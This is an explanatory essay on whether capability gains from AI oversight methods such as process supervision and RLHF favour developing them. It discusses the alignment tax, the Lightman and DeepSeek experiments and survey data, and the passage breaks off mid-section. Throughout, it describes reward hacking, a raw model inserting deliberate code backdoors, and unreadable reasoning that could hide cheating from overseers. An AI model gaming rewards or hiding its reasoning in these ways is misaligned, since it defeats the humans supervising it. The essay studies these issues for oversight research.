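# Whether capability spillover from AI oversight methods counts for or against developing them

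## Oversight methods, the alignment tax and the two positions

An oversight method is a technique people use, often with AI help, to judge or correct what an AI system does. Some of these methods also make the system more capable. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's mathematics can, with little change, help the model get more problems right. Some AI safety researchers count this extra ability in favour of the methods, because AI companies will then want to use them. Others count it against them, because it may bring more powerful systems sooner without making anyone better able to control them.

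### Why supervising a capable model is hard

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour with feedback. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most familiar version, the scores come from people's ratings. This works as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Where they can't, training rewards whatever looks good to them, and a model can end up scoring well without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

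Human raters fall short partly because they lack time and partly because they lack skill. An agent (a model that carries out a task over many actions) may act faster than a person can review its work, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes, or it may operate outside the reviewer's expertise. Scalable oversight is meant to keep working on tasks that unaided humans cannot judge well, and its two standard definitions reflect these same two limits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 wanted to make effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues in 2022 wanted to supervise systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills.

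Many proposals break a hard judgement into easier ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the general scheme, which is to split a task into subtasks that people can evaluate, have people check them, and combine their verdicts to judge the whole task. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judges the arguments. It is unclear whether any of these methods work on the "fuzzy" research tasks where supervision is hardest, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known documented case of a frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced models) using such protocols in production. The methods at the centre of the spillover dispute are simpler and can be illustrated with a school arithmetic problem.

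### One sum, two kinds of feedback

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. One problem was to find how many masks a man uses every two days if he changes his face mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12, but justified this step with the nonsensical statement that there are "2 days in a day".

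Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so this solution counts as correct and the model learns to produce more like it. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so the first step passes and the second fails.

The mask problem was not an isolated case. Among solutions with correct final answers, human annotators found a bad step in 19.8% of those from a model trained only on final answers, against 11.4% of those from a model trained on worked solutions written by people. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%), so a test of final answers would have missed the difference. The annotators disagreed often enough that the 19.8% and 11.4% figures have wide margins of error. Uesato and colleagues expect the problem to be worse outside mathematics, because a bad step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, whereas an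 assistant that manipulates its users may get better ratings for it.

People cannot rate every answer a model gives in training, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict the ratings. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model scores each step. To build a process reward model, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect, and trained a model to predict those labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the step scores to get a score for the whole solution, which is the estimated probability that every step is right. If the two steps of the mask solution scored 0.98 and 0.05 (invented figures), the whole solution would score 0.049 even though its final answer is right.

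In practice, the two kinds of reward model can be more alike than their definitions suggest. In the school-maths experiment, the outcome model's scores agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

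Reward models of this sort are verifiers, the general name for programs or models that judge whether an answer or argument is correct. Some verifiers involve no learning, such as a script that compares 12 with the answer key. A process reward model only predicts correctness, so a model in training can find ways to fool it (reward hacking), as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. A programmed check applies a fixed rule instead, but someone has to be able to write that rule.

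Developers can also use ratings from an AI model instead of a human, which is called AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, this feedback follows a set of written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes these principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. In a related approach, Lightman and colleagues used their largest process reward model to do the labelling for their smaller experiments, because human labels were so expensive.

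### Why one scorer has two uses

A good process reward model gives a lower score at the second step of the mask problem, so a teacher, or an engineer checking the model, can go straight to the line that failed. The scores also help a person decide when to distrust the whole answer. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of questions where the scorer was least confident, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7% on the questions it answered.

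The other use, which needs no human reader, is to have the model write many solutions, score them all and keep the best. In the same study, with 96 solutions per problem, the final answer was wrong 22.3% of the time when chosen by majority vote and 14.1% of the time when chosen with the process reward model. Among right answers, the share with bad reasoning also fell, from 11.4% to 3.5%. Developers can then train the model on the chosen solutions, which keeps some of the improvement after the scorer is no longer running. On harder problems, Lightman and colleagues found that a process reward model picked out right answers more often than an outcome reward model did.

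The scorer is the same in both uses. A company that only wants accuracy can run the selection without showing anyone the step scores, and so benefit from oversight research without doing any oversight. How far either use extends is also uncertain. The evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and code, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, and open-ended agent work often lacks the step labels used to train such a scorer.

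### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by using the safer method instead of the less safe one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the performance part as a subtraction:

tax = general test score before safety training − general test score after it

If a model scores 70 before an oversight method is applied and 66 afterwards, the alignment tax is 4 points. If the score stays at 70, the tax is zero, and if it rises to 73, the tax is −3 points. This last case is a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. Lightman and colleagues used that phrase for process supervision in mathematics.

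The measured tax depends on how the models are compared. A developer could shrink it by doing less safety training, which is why *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the lost capability at a fixed level of safety. The choice of baseline can also change whether the tax is positive or negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay, treats RLHF as an example of a negative tax, but one commenter objects that the comparison should be with the same training aimed at helpfulness alone. Suppose the raw text predictor scores 70, a model trained to be helpful and harmless scores 75, and a model trained only to be helpful scores 76. The tax is −5 measured against the raw model but +1 measured against the helpful-only model, which is what a careless competitor would sell.

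Performance is also only one part of the alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates performance taxes from development taxes (staff, computing and payments to human raters) and from delays to deployment. Leike prefers to measure the performance tax in computing rather than test points. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100%. For process supervision, the performance tax was negative but the development tax was positive. The large step scorer that Lightman and colleagues trained needed about 800,000 step labels from people, while outcome labels for mathematics cost almost nothing because a program can check the answers.

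### Capability spillover and differential progress

A negative tax means that a method benefits the developer who uses it on balance, whereas capability spillover is the gain in general AI ability that safety research produces as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this spillover a capabilities externality and illustrate it with three models. Model B scores higher than model A on a safety measure but is no more capable. Model C scores higher than A on safety and is also more capable, and that extra capability is the spillover. They give training on human preferences as an example, because users prefer smarter models and a model that fits those preferences better will tend to be smarter.

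Spillover and a negative tax often occur together, as with the step scorer, but either can occur without the other. A safety team can incur a tax on its own model and still publish a training technique that other companies use purely for performance. A method can also improve scores on one narrow test, making its tax negative there, while adding very little to general ability.

Whether spillover does harm depends partly on timing, and both camps draw on an older idea about this. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The shorter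 term, differential progress, refers to speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Under this proposal, defences against nanotechnology weapons should be in place before the weapons spread, and research on vaccines and diagnostics should run ahead of work on biological warfare agents.

Bostrom's original statement is less hostile to spillover than its later use in AI safety might suggest. He held that advances which help offence and defence equally are neutral for security, or even welcome if a responsible country makes them. He also wanted superintelligence early, because he thought its dangers would have to be faced eventually and it would help with other risks. His examples do not cover the case where the protection and the hazard are the same piece of software. A vaccine and a pathogen are separate, so a funder can back only the vaccine, whereas a process reward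 model that helps a reviewer also raises a rival system's scores.

### The two positions

The adoption position holds that companies will go on building more capable AI and won't keep using safety methods that make their products worse while competitors do without. If a method improves performance, developers will adopt it out of self-interest, without regulation, and the training of the most advanced models will then rest on feedback that people can inspect. *The case for a negative alignment tax* offers RLHF as the precedent. It made outputs less toxic, and the leading labs all adopted it because it improved the product. The essay's best case is a technique that removes the danger of catastrophe and is so useful that nobody can compete without it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) made a more modest argument, that a negative tax could increase adoption.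 Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further and holds that competition has already created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. On this view the spillover does little harm, because somebody else would soon have found the same gain.

The sceptical position accepts that companies will adopt whatever works but denies that this makes AI safer. On this view, companies would pursue more useful models anyway, so by helping them, safety researchers put scarce effort into the least neglected part of the field and hasten the arrival of the systems they worry about. The resulting oversight may also give no real assurance of safety. David Krueger, in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, thinks developers should stick to behaviour that people can competently judge and not try to build, say, an AI chief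 executive. Without that ambition, scalable oversight looks to him mostly like capabilities research. His main objection is that the argument for a system's safety is circular, because it depends on the safety of the AI assistant that helped check the system, and nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant. Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers should avoid advancing general capabilities where they can and leave that work to others.

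A survey reported in *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that few researchers hold the sceptical view in its strictest form. Of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done. Rejecting a blanket ban is a long way short of welcoming the spillover, though. The positions part ways at five links, and it is quite possible to side with one camp on some of them and with the other on the rest:

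- Adoption: whether better performance is what gets developers to take up an oversight method, and whether they would have taken it up regardless.
- Effect on oversight: whether a method that companies adopt for performance still lets people see and correct errors, or whether companies keep the selection of good answers and drop the inspection.
- Size of the speed-up: how much sooner new capabilities arrive, after allowing for replaceability, the degree to which others would have made the same advance soon anyway.
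- Weighing: how much lost time a given gain in safety is worth, and how much of that gain disappears through risk compensation, where developers take more risk because a safety measure has made each unit of activity safer.
- Publication: whether researchers who find such a method should release it, delay it or keep it from developers who would use it for performance alone.

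## The argument that better performance brings adoption

Safety researchers who want companies to use safer methods can either persuade them to pay the alignment tax or try to reduce it. This distinction comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, according to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. Persuasion can mean winning over one company at a time or helping several to coordinate. The adoption argument relies on reduction alone, taken far enough that the tax falls below zero. Its premises are:

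1. Developers choose the training methods that give them the best-performing models.
2. If a safer method also performs best, they will choose it without persuasion.
3. Once they have chosen it, the method shapes how the most advanced models are trained.
4. That shaping makes the models safer.

Safety researchers should therefore look for methods with a negative tax, and shouldn't reject a method because it also makes models more capable. Researchers at OpenAI gave a short version of this argument in 2023, based on an experiment in mathematics. AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, argued for a general version in 2024.

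### What companies compare

The case for premise 1 is commercial. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reasons that competing companies start from roughly equal raw models and that their customers can easily switch supplier. A safer model that does worse at what a customer wants will lose that customer, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards hindered some legitimate uses, and the competitors became more widely used, though Leike notes that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

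Leike's example of a negative tax is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback. Human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the much larger raw GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, so OpenAI accepted a noticeable development tax for a method that improved the product.

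A negative alignment tax would do more for adoption than a tax of zero. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* treats zero as the best case, since a developer who loses nothing by aligning a system has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. But that developer also has no commercial reason to switch methods, and switching takes engineers' time, which the gains from a negative tax can offset.

But companies compare more than performance. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes performance, cost and date (how soon a method is ready). It rates schemes that train advanced AI to hold human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not very competitive on date, because they are probably harder to get right. Such a method could perform best and still arrive after companies had committed to another one.

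Adoption also doesn't always require a low tax. Leike points out that AI systems doing alignment research inside a company don't compete for customers. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. So premise 1 is more plausible for models on sale than for the internal work where safety might matter most.

### The experiment in mathematics

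The best-known evidence for a negative tax comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared process and outcome supervision. The earlier DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues had found the two about equally accurate on school arithmetic. The OpenAI team used a stronger model (GPT-4 before any human-feedback training), many more labels and a much harder problem set, MATH.

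Labellers read solutions written by the model and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. The training set contained about 800,000 step labels, from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because labelling obvious mistakes would have improved the scorer little. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way instead of at random made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

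The trained process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its step scores, so a single low-scoring step gave the whole solution a low score. To test it, the team had the solution-writing model generate 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems kept out of training. For each problem, the team took the solution with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection (here N = 1,860), and a program checked its final answer. For comparison, the team also selected solutions with an outcome reward model and by majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. A second test used 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics contests, with 100 solutions each.

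| How the answer was chosen | MATH problems solved | Exam and contest questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the process model led the outcome model by 29 problems out of 500, and its lead grew as the number of solutions rose. The second test matters because its questions came out after OpenAI had compiled the model's original training data, which may have included some MATH problems. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the outcome model did worse than a simple vote.

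Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison wasn't fair. The outcome model learned from roughly ten times as much data, while the process model learned from solutions chosen to be difficult. They therefore ran a controlled version with much smaller models, in which the large process model supplied the labels instead of humans and every scorer learned from the same solutions. Process supervision performed better at every amount of data. These results may also explain why the DeepMind study found a tie, since the two methods perform about equally when there are few step labels and many outcome labels.

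Lightman and colleagues based their claim of a negative alignment tax on these results, and they released the labels to encourage further research. They cautioned that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. When OpenAI announced the work, it wrote that the tax was negative "at least in the math domain".

The experiment measured accuracy, not a safety property, as forum readers immediately pointed out. One observed that the results were about getting more capability out of a model, with only an analogy to connect them to safety. Another asked what "aligned" could even mean for a mathematics problem. The DeepMind study had come closer to measuring something related to safety, because its annotators counted how many right answers had bad reasoning. But that study found better reasoning at about equal accuracy, and the OpenAI study found better accuracy without checking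 the reasoning behind the chosen answers. Neither showed process supervision clearly ahead in both accuracy and reasoning, which is what a negative tax on a *safer* method would require.

Premise 3 also has a gap. OpenAI's announcement describes process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse, but in the experiment the step labels trained only the process reward model, which scores solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use it to train the model that writes the solutions, though they called that a natural next step. They showed that a process reward model is better at choosing among many solutions. The claim that training a frontier model with one would make that model safer was a further guess.

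The paper gives reasons for premise 4 but no measurement. A model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit flaws in how people judge those outcomes. Rewarding each step favours reasoning that people have approved and can scrutinise more easily. These reasons are sensible, but they would apply equally if process supervision had lowered accuracy, so the MATH result does not strengthen them.

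### AE Studio's general case

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, published in September 2024, AE Studio took the view that the commercial pull towards more capable AI is too strong to resist. Its ideal was therefore a method that removes the danger of catastrophe and is also "competitively necessary", which it would prefer to a method that made models equally safe without affecting capability. It granted that no robust version of this ideal existed yet, and that it would be unwise to push ahead with capabilities work in the meantime.

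AE Studio admitted that its examples fall far short of the ideal. The main one is RLHF, and part of the evidence for it is a 2022 Anthropic result. Alignment training made Anthropic's large models more capable, but models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. The effect apparently can depend on model size, so a method that reduces capability in a small experiment might still increase it in a frontier model.

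A second example was o1, a model that OpenAI had just released, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. AE Studio called it the strongest evidence to date that rewarding each step improves both ability and safety, and cited a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it used process supervision. Another online essay, *o1 is a bad idea*, describes the training differently, as rewarding any pattern that leads to better answers, which could include a private language that people can't read. On that description, o1 is a success for outcome supervision, so the example supports the adoption argument only if AE Studio guessed right about how OpenAI trained it.

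AE Studio was most excited about "prosocial" designs, which would build other people's interests into an AI system's goals, though these were more research hopes than results. AE Studio's follow-up essay, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), lists ten recent pieces of research. The first is Aligner, a small model that corrects a larger model's answers and makes them more helpful as well as more harmless and honest.

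In AE Studio's own survey, about 65% of alignment researchers disagreed that alignment and capabilities work are mutually exclusive, and 70% rejected a ban on alignment research that had "some probability" of advancing capabilities. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. "Some probability" could be a tiny one, as a commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected, so even a researcher who worries a lot about spillover could disagree with the statement. AE Studio gave the fuller results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), where more than 60% of the same researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The company's interpretation was that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work is unlikely to add much.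 That is a reason to think spillover is harmless, but it doesn't support the adoption argument's claim that spillover is useful.

AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers through forum posts, with a $40 donation to charity for each. One reader, who had abandoned the survey halfway, also questioned the sample, expecting the respondents to be mostly junior. AE Studio answered that about 80% had funding for their alignment work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. That seems a reasonable sample of the field, but the wording of the questions is a bigger problem.

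### Disputes over what the tax measures

The comments under the essay are a harder test of the argument than the survey is, because several of them depend on what "alignment tax" means. One commenter argued that a tax belongs to a particular application, not to a technique. The example was an agent that thinks through the consequences of each action before taking it. Its developer can have it consider whether the action will work, what it will cost, whether it is ethical, or all three. Thinking ahead makes the agent more capable, but considering ethics as well takes slightly longer, so the safe application still has a small positive tax. For the same reason, the commenter objected that RLHF should be compared with training for helpfulness alone.

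AE Studio conceded that it may be too simple to label whole techniques, but still distinguished techniques that developers *can* use for either alignment or capabilities from those that inherently improve both. It put RLHF in the second group, on the grounds that every major lab uses it, including some that hardly seem to care about alignment. Their use of RLHF shows that it improves the product, but not that the safety part of the training is responsible. Another commenter made this point about GPT-4, which AE Studio had called both more useful and more aligned than its raw version. Training a model to answer questions makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while training it to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and slightly less useful, so a comparison with the raw model shows only the combined effect.

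A third commenter gave an example of a real positive tax, in which the raw model would sometimes write professional code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor, while the safety-trained model would reliably write novice code without one. Comparisons of average helpfulness don't measure this tradeoff, because a raw model that ignores instructions scores badly on both usefulness and alignment.

The objection that does most damage to the general case separates three quantities:

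- the gap in difficulty between the easiest safe AI and the easiest dangerous AI, among systems powerful enough to transform society;
- the expected gap in difficulty between the transformative AI that people are likely to build if it has to be safe, and the kind they are likely to build if it doesn't;
- the average amount by which effort spent on alignment reduces the capability or usefulness of AI.

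The third can be negative while the first two stay positive. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100 units of work and a safe one takes 150 (invented figures), and alignment researchers find a training method that saves 10 units on either, reducing the totals to 90 and 140. Alignment research has made AI easier to build, so its average tax is negative. But the safe system still takes 50 units more work than the dangerous one, and the dangerous one is now easier to build. The commenter thought it "way too hasty" to call this situation optimistic.

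AE Studio agreed that a gain in capability from alignment research doesn't by itself make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It replied that it wasn't celebrating every such gain, but wanted methods strong enough that a company seeking maximum capability would switch to them and give up routes that offer similar gains without the safety. In the example, a method that saved nothing on the dangerous system would have to save more than 50 units on the safe one. This reply makes the ideal defensible, but the evidence offered doesn't show that any method meets it. The MATH result, RLHF and the other examples all concern the performance of existing models, and none of them shows that safe transformative AI has become easier to build than unsafe AI.

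Another commenter pointed out that alignment work that raises performance still has a positive tax if the lab knows a more cost-effective way to raise capability. Suppose a million dollars of step labels adds 6 points to a test score, and a million dollars of extra computing adds 9. The labels have a negative tax compared with doing nothing, but a positive tax of 3 points compared with the extra computing. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities, and that those are the ones worth pursuing.

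That is a fair answer, but it makes premise 2 much harder to satisfy, because the safer method now has to beat every other use of the budget as well as the less safe method. Lightman and colleagues did not test this, but they give one reason to think process supervision could compare better outside mathematics. Where no answer key exists, a person checking whether a solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway, so a step-level label should cost about as much as an outcome label.

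One commenter also attacked premise 4, arguing that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse because it trains models to avoid only those actions that people can recognise as bad, which hides the failures researchers need to see. The commenter added that RLHF makes AI more profitable, which leads to more AI. For example, the commenter said, RLHF can produce a moderator that removes spam accounts or a spam account that sounds human, and the second is easier. AE Studio agreed that RLHF is far from perfect and probably won't scale, but said that without some such technique, frontier models would explain how to make anthrax or bombs to anyone who asked. The two were partly talking about different dangers, since AE Studio's reply concerns people who misuse current models, while the commenter was worried about later systems whose bad behaviour nobody can spot.

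### Google DeepMind's narrower aim

Google DeepMind has since adopted a cautious version of the idea as a research aim. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), its researchers expect safer designs to perform somewhat worse, and they want to "expand the Pareto frontier", the set of designs that nobody can make safer without losing performance, or better-performing without losing safety. Expanding it usually means making a safe design perform better, so that choosing it sacrifices less performance. Sometimes, they add, a design might improve both, such as models that write out their reasoning before answering. The written reasoning improves the answers and lets an overseer see when a model is planning to cheat.

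Shah and colleagues treat the negative tax as a lucky case, and most of the designs they later discuss have a positive tax. Agents that settle for a good-enough action, or choose at random among the best few, are less likely to find ways to game their rewards. They also plan and act less well in general, and the researchers don't expect the benefit to justify the lost performance. A stricter method related to process supervision rewards an agent for plans that a trusted overseer approves of, regardless of how the plans later turn out. In tests this has prevented some reward hacking that takes several steps, but a naive version might leave agents unable to plan far ahead.

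The tax on a given design can also rise over time. Current agents are unreliable enough that users want them to ask before doing anything important, so a safety feature that makes them ask doesn't make the product less appealing. As agents improve, users may prefer to let them act without asking, and the same feature would then make the product less appealing. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to measure the trade-off for each design in conditions close to real use.

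The same could happen with their one example of a double benefit, readable reasoning. They warn that agents might perform significantly better if their reasoning took a form people can't read. A company that had adopted readable reasoning because it performed best would then have the same reason to drop it.

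## What frontier developers adopted and what they dropped

If better performance leads to adoption, the two methods that defenders of the argument cite most often should both have lasted. RLHF spread across the industry, and its descendants are still in use. Process supervision had better experimental evidence for a negative tax, but less than two years after OpenAI published that evidence, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models for its best-known reasoning model and abandoned them. Much of the public record comes from Chinese developers, who release their models' weights (the trained parameters) and describe their training in some detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about theirs.

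### How preference training spread

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on people's comparisons of answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published later that year, used an AI model instead of people to compare answers for harmlessness, but still relied on human ratings for helpfulness.

DeepSeek kept this structure but changed most of the parts. It used AI feedback to make a model more helpful, whereas Anthropic had used it to make one less harmful. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of the company's R1 model, an earlier DeepSeek model compared pairs of answers for helpfulness. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order in case it favoured a position, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness. It trained a separate reward model for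 safety on responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines.

DeepSeek also limited what these reward models could influence. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to minimize interference with the reasoning before it. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

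Comparing R1 with R1-Zero, a sister model trained only on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, shows the commercial reason for preference training. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. The two were nearly equal on AIME, an American mathematics contest (77.9% and 79.8%), and R1 was slightly worse on graduate-level science questions. R1 also learned from written examples that R1-Zero never saw, so preference rewards can't explain the whole improvement. Still, R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, which few customers would want.

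To fix the language switching, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. Its own tests showed that this slightly reduced performance, but it accepted the loss because people found the result easier to read. This counts against the strictest version of the adoption argument, in which developers always choose whatever scores best. Readable reasoning also helps an overseer, and DeepSeek chose it without regulation.

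The safety part of the package was much weaker. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts. An external filter, which DeepSeek calls a risk control system, reduced that to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer. People who run the downloaded weights themselves don't get the filter unless they add one. A developer can therefore use preference training to make a far more pleasant product and still depend on a separate system to stop misuse.

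### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used no learned reward model at all. A program compared the final answer with the answer key, or ran the model's code against test cases, and a second rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training compared each attempt with the others:

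advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every step of a right attempt more likely, including any bad ones, so the mask solution with "2 days in a day" would get the full +1.73. With this method, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero also began to check its own work and try other approaches, though nobody had rewarded those habits directly.

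*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale.
- A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

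DeepSeek still thought that process reward models were good at picking the best of several finished solutions, but said that in large-scale training their benefits were limited compared with the extra computing they needed. This is compatible with the OpenAI result, since Lightman and colleagues had tested only selection. A scorer that ranks a fixed set of solutions is exposed only to the mistakes already in them, whereas a model that trains against the scorer for thousands of steps gets more reward for any mistake the scorer misses, and so learns to make more of them.

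DeepSeek wrote that its failures with process reward models didn't prove the approach unworkable. It also rejected learned outcome reward models for reasoning, so its objection was to learned scorers in general. It could do without them because a program can check answers in mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that checkable answers made process reward models unnecessary, and that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective work such as creative writing.

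### Whether step labels were needed

The traditional case for step labels is that they make learning easier. When a model is trained only on whether a 20-step solution ended correctly, the label doesn't show which steps contributed to the result. If each step offered ten choices, there would be 10²⁰ possible solutions but only 200 step-choice pairs, so outcome supervision might seem to need vastly more data.

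Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this is wrong in theory. Their main theorem is that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than reinforcement learning from step feedback. Coverage means, roughly, that the training data include the kinds of situations and choices a good solver would meet. The proof uses a lemma that connects rewards for whole solutions to the mismatch, at individual steps, between the training data and the behaviour the learner is trying to evaluate.

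A second theorem shows how to get step scores without step labels. It applies when the learner has a verifier or can finish a partial solution many times over. The score for a step is then its advantage:

advantage of a step = expected final reward after the step − expected final reward before it

If adding a line to a half-written solution raises a model's chance of finishing it correctly from 40% to 70%, that line scores +0.3. Jia and colleagues proved that such scores, computed for any policy (any way of choosing steps), can serve as an optimal process reward model.

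They conclude that the performance gap in earlier experiments probably came from limitations of the algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcomes. If so, the negative tax on process supervision reflected the training methods available in 2023, and better algorithms could remove it. But the theorems don't cover whether the reasoning is sound, and a score based on outcomes would probably reward the bad step in the mask solution. Human step labels may therefore be worth paying for as oversight even if they aren't needed for performance.

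### Models that judge steps without step labels

Process reward models might still have survived as judges, even if they were poor trainers. Here too they fell behind. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, used ProcessBench, a test of whether a model can spot errors in worked mathematics. It combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so that a judge can't score well by approving everything. One model in the study accepted every correct school-maths solution but caught only 15.5% of the flawed ones, and scored 26.8 out of 100 on that set. Reasoning models with instructions to act as judges did better than models built for the job:

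| Judge | Training for judging steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None, only instructions | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None, only instructions | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with OpenAI's step labels | Process reward model | 56.5 |

Feng and colleagues describe the two winners as products of pure reinforcement learning, but R1 also learned from written examples. The winners also reason at length before giving a verdict, while the process reward models in the table score steps directly. The researchers' own training run is cleaner evidence. They rewarded a small base model only for correct final answers, and its ability to judge steps improved along with its accuracy, often before accuracy did. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites ProcessBench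 for the finding that trained process reward models do worse than suitably prompted ordinary models on problems that differ from their training data.

Process reward models' advantage in selecting solutions also shrank. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, the process reward model clearly beat a majority vote. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with R1 and QwQ-32B on three recent contests, using the 72-billion-parameter scorer from the table. With 64 solutions per problem, the scorer and the majority vote tied on every contest. When each model ranked its own solutions instead, it usually matched the vote or beat it by only one or two questions on contests of about 30. A company with a strong reasoning model therefore had little reason to buy hundreds of thousands of step labels to improve selection.

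These self-taught judges are still a poor basis for overseeing work on hard problems. R1's verdicts were right about 82% of the time on problems it could solve, but only 69% on problems it couldn't. On one difficult contest problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its own 64 solutions, and only 2 of those 55 were correct. Such a judge can still improve accuracy a little when used to select among solutions, because selection only requires ranking them, but its approval is too unreliable for a person deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

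### Graders for work without an answer key

Outcome rewards don't work where no program can check the outcome, as with mathematical proofs, where the argument itself is the answer. DeepSeek returned to learned judges in November 2025 for this reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported that models rewarded for correct final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often approved proofs with obvious flaws. The company's solution had three parts.

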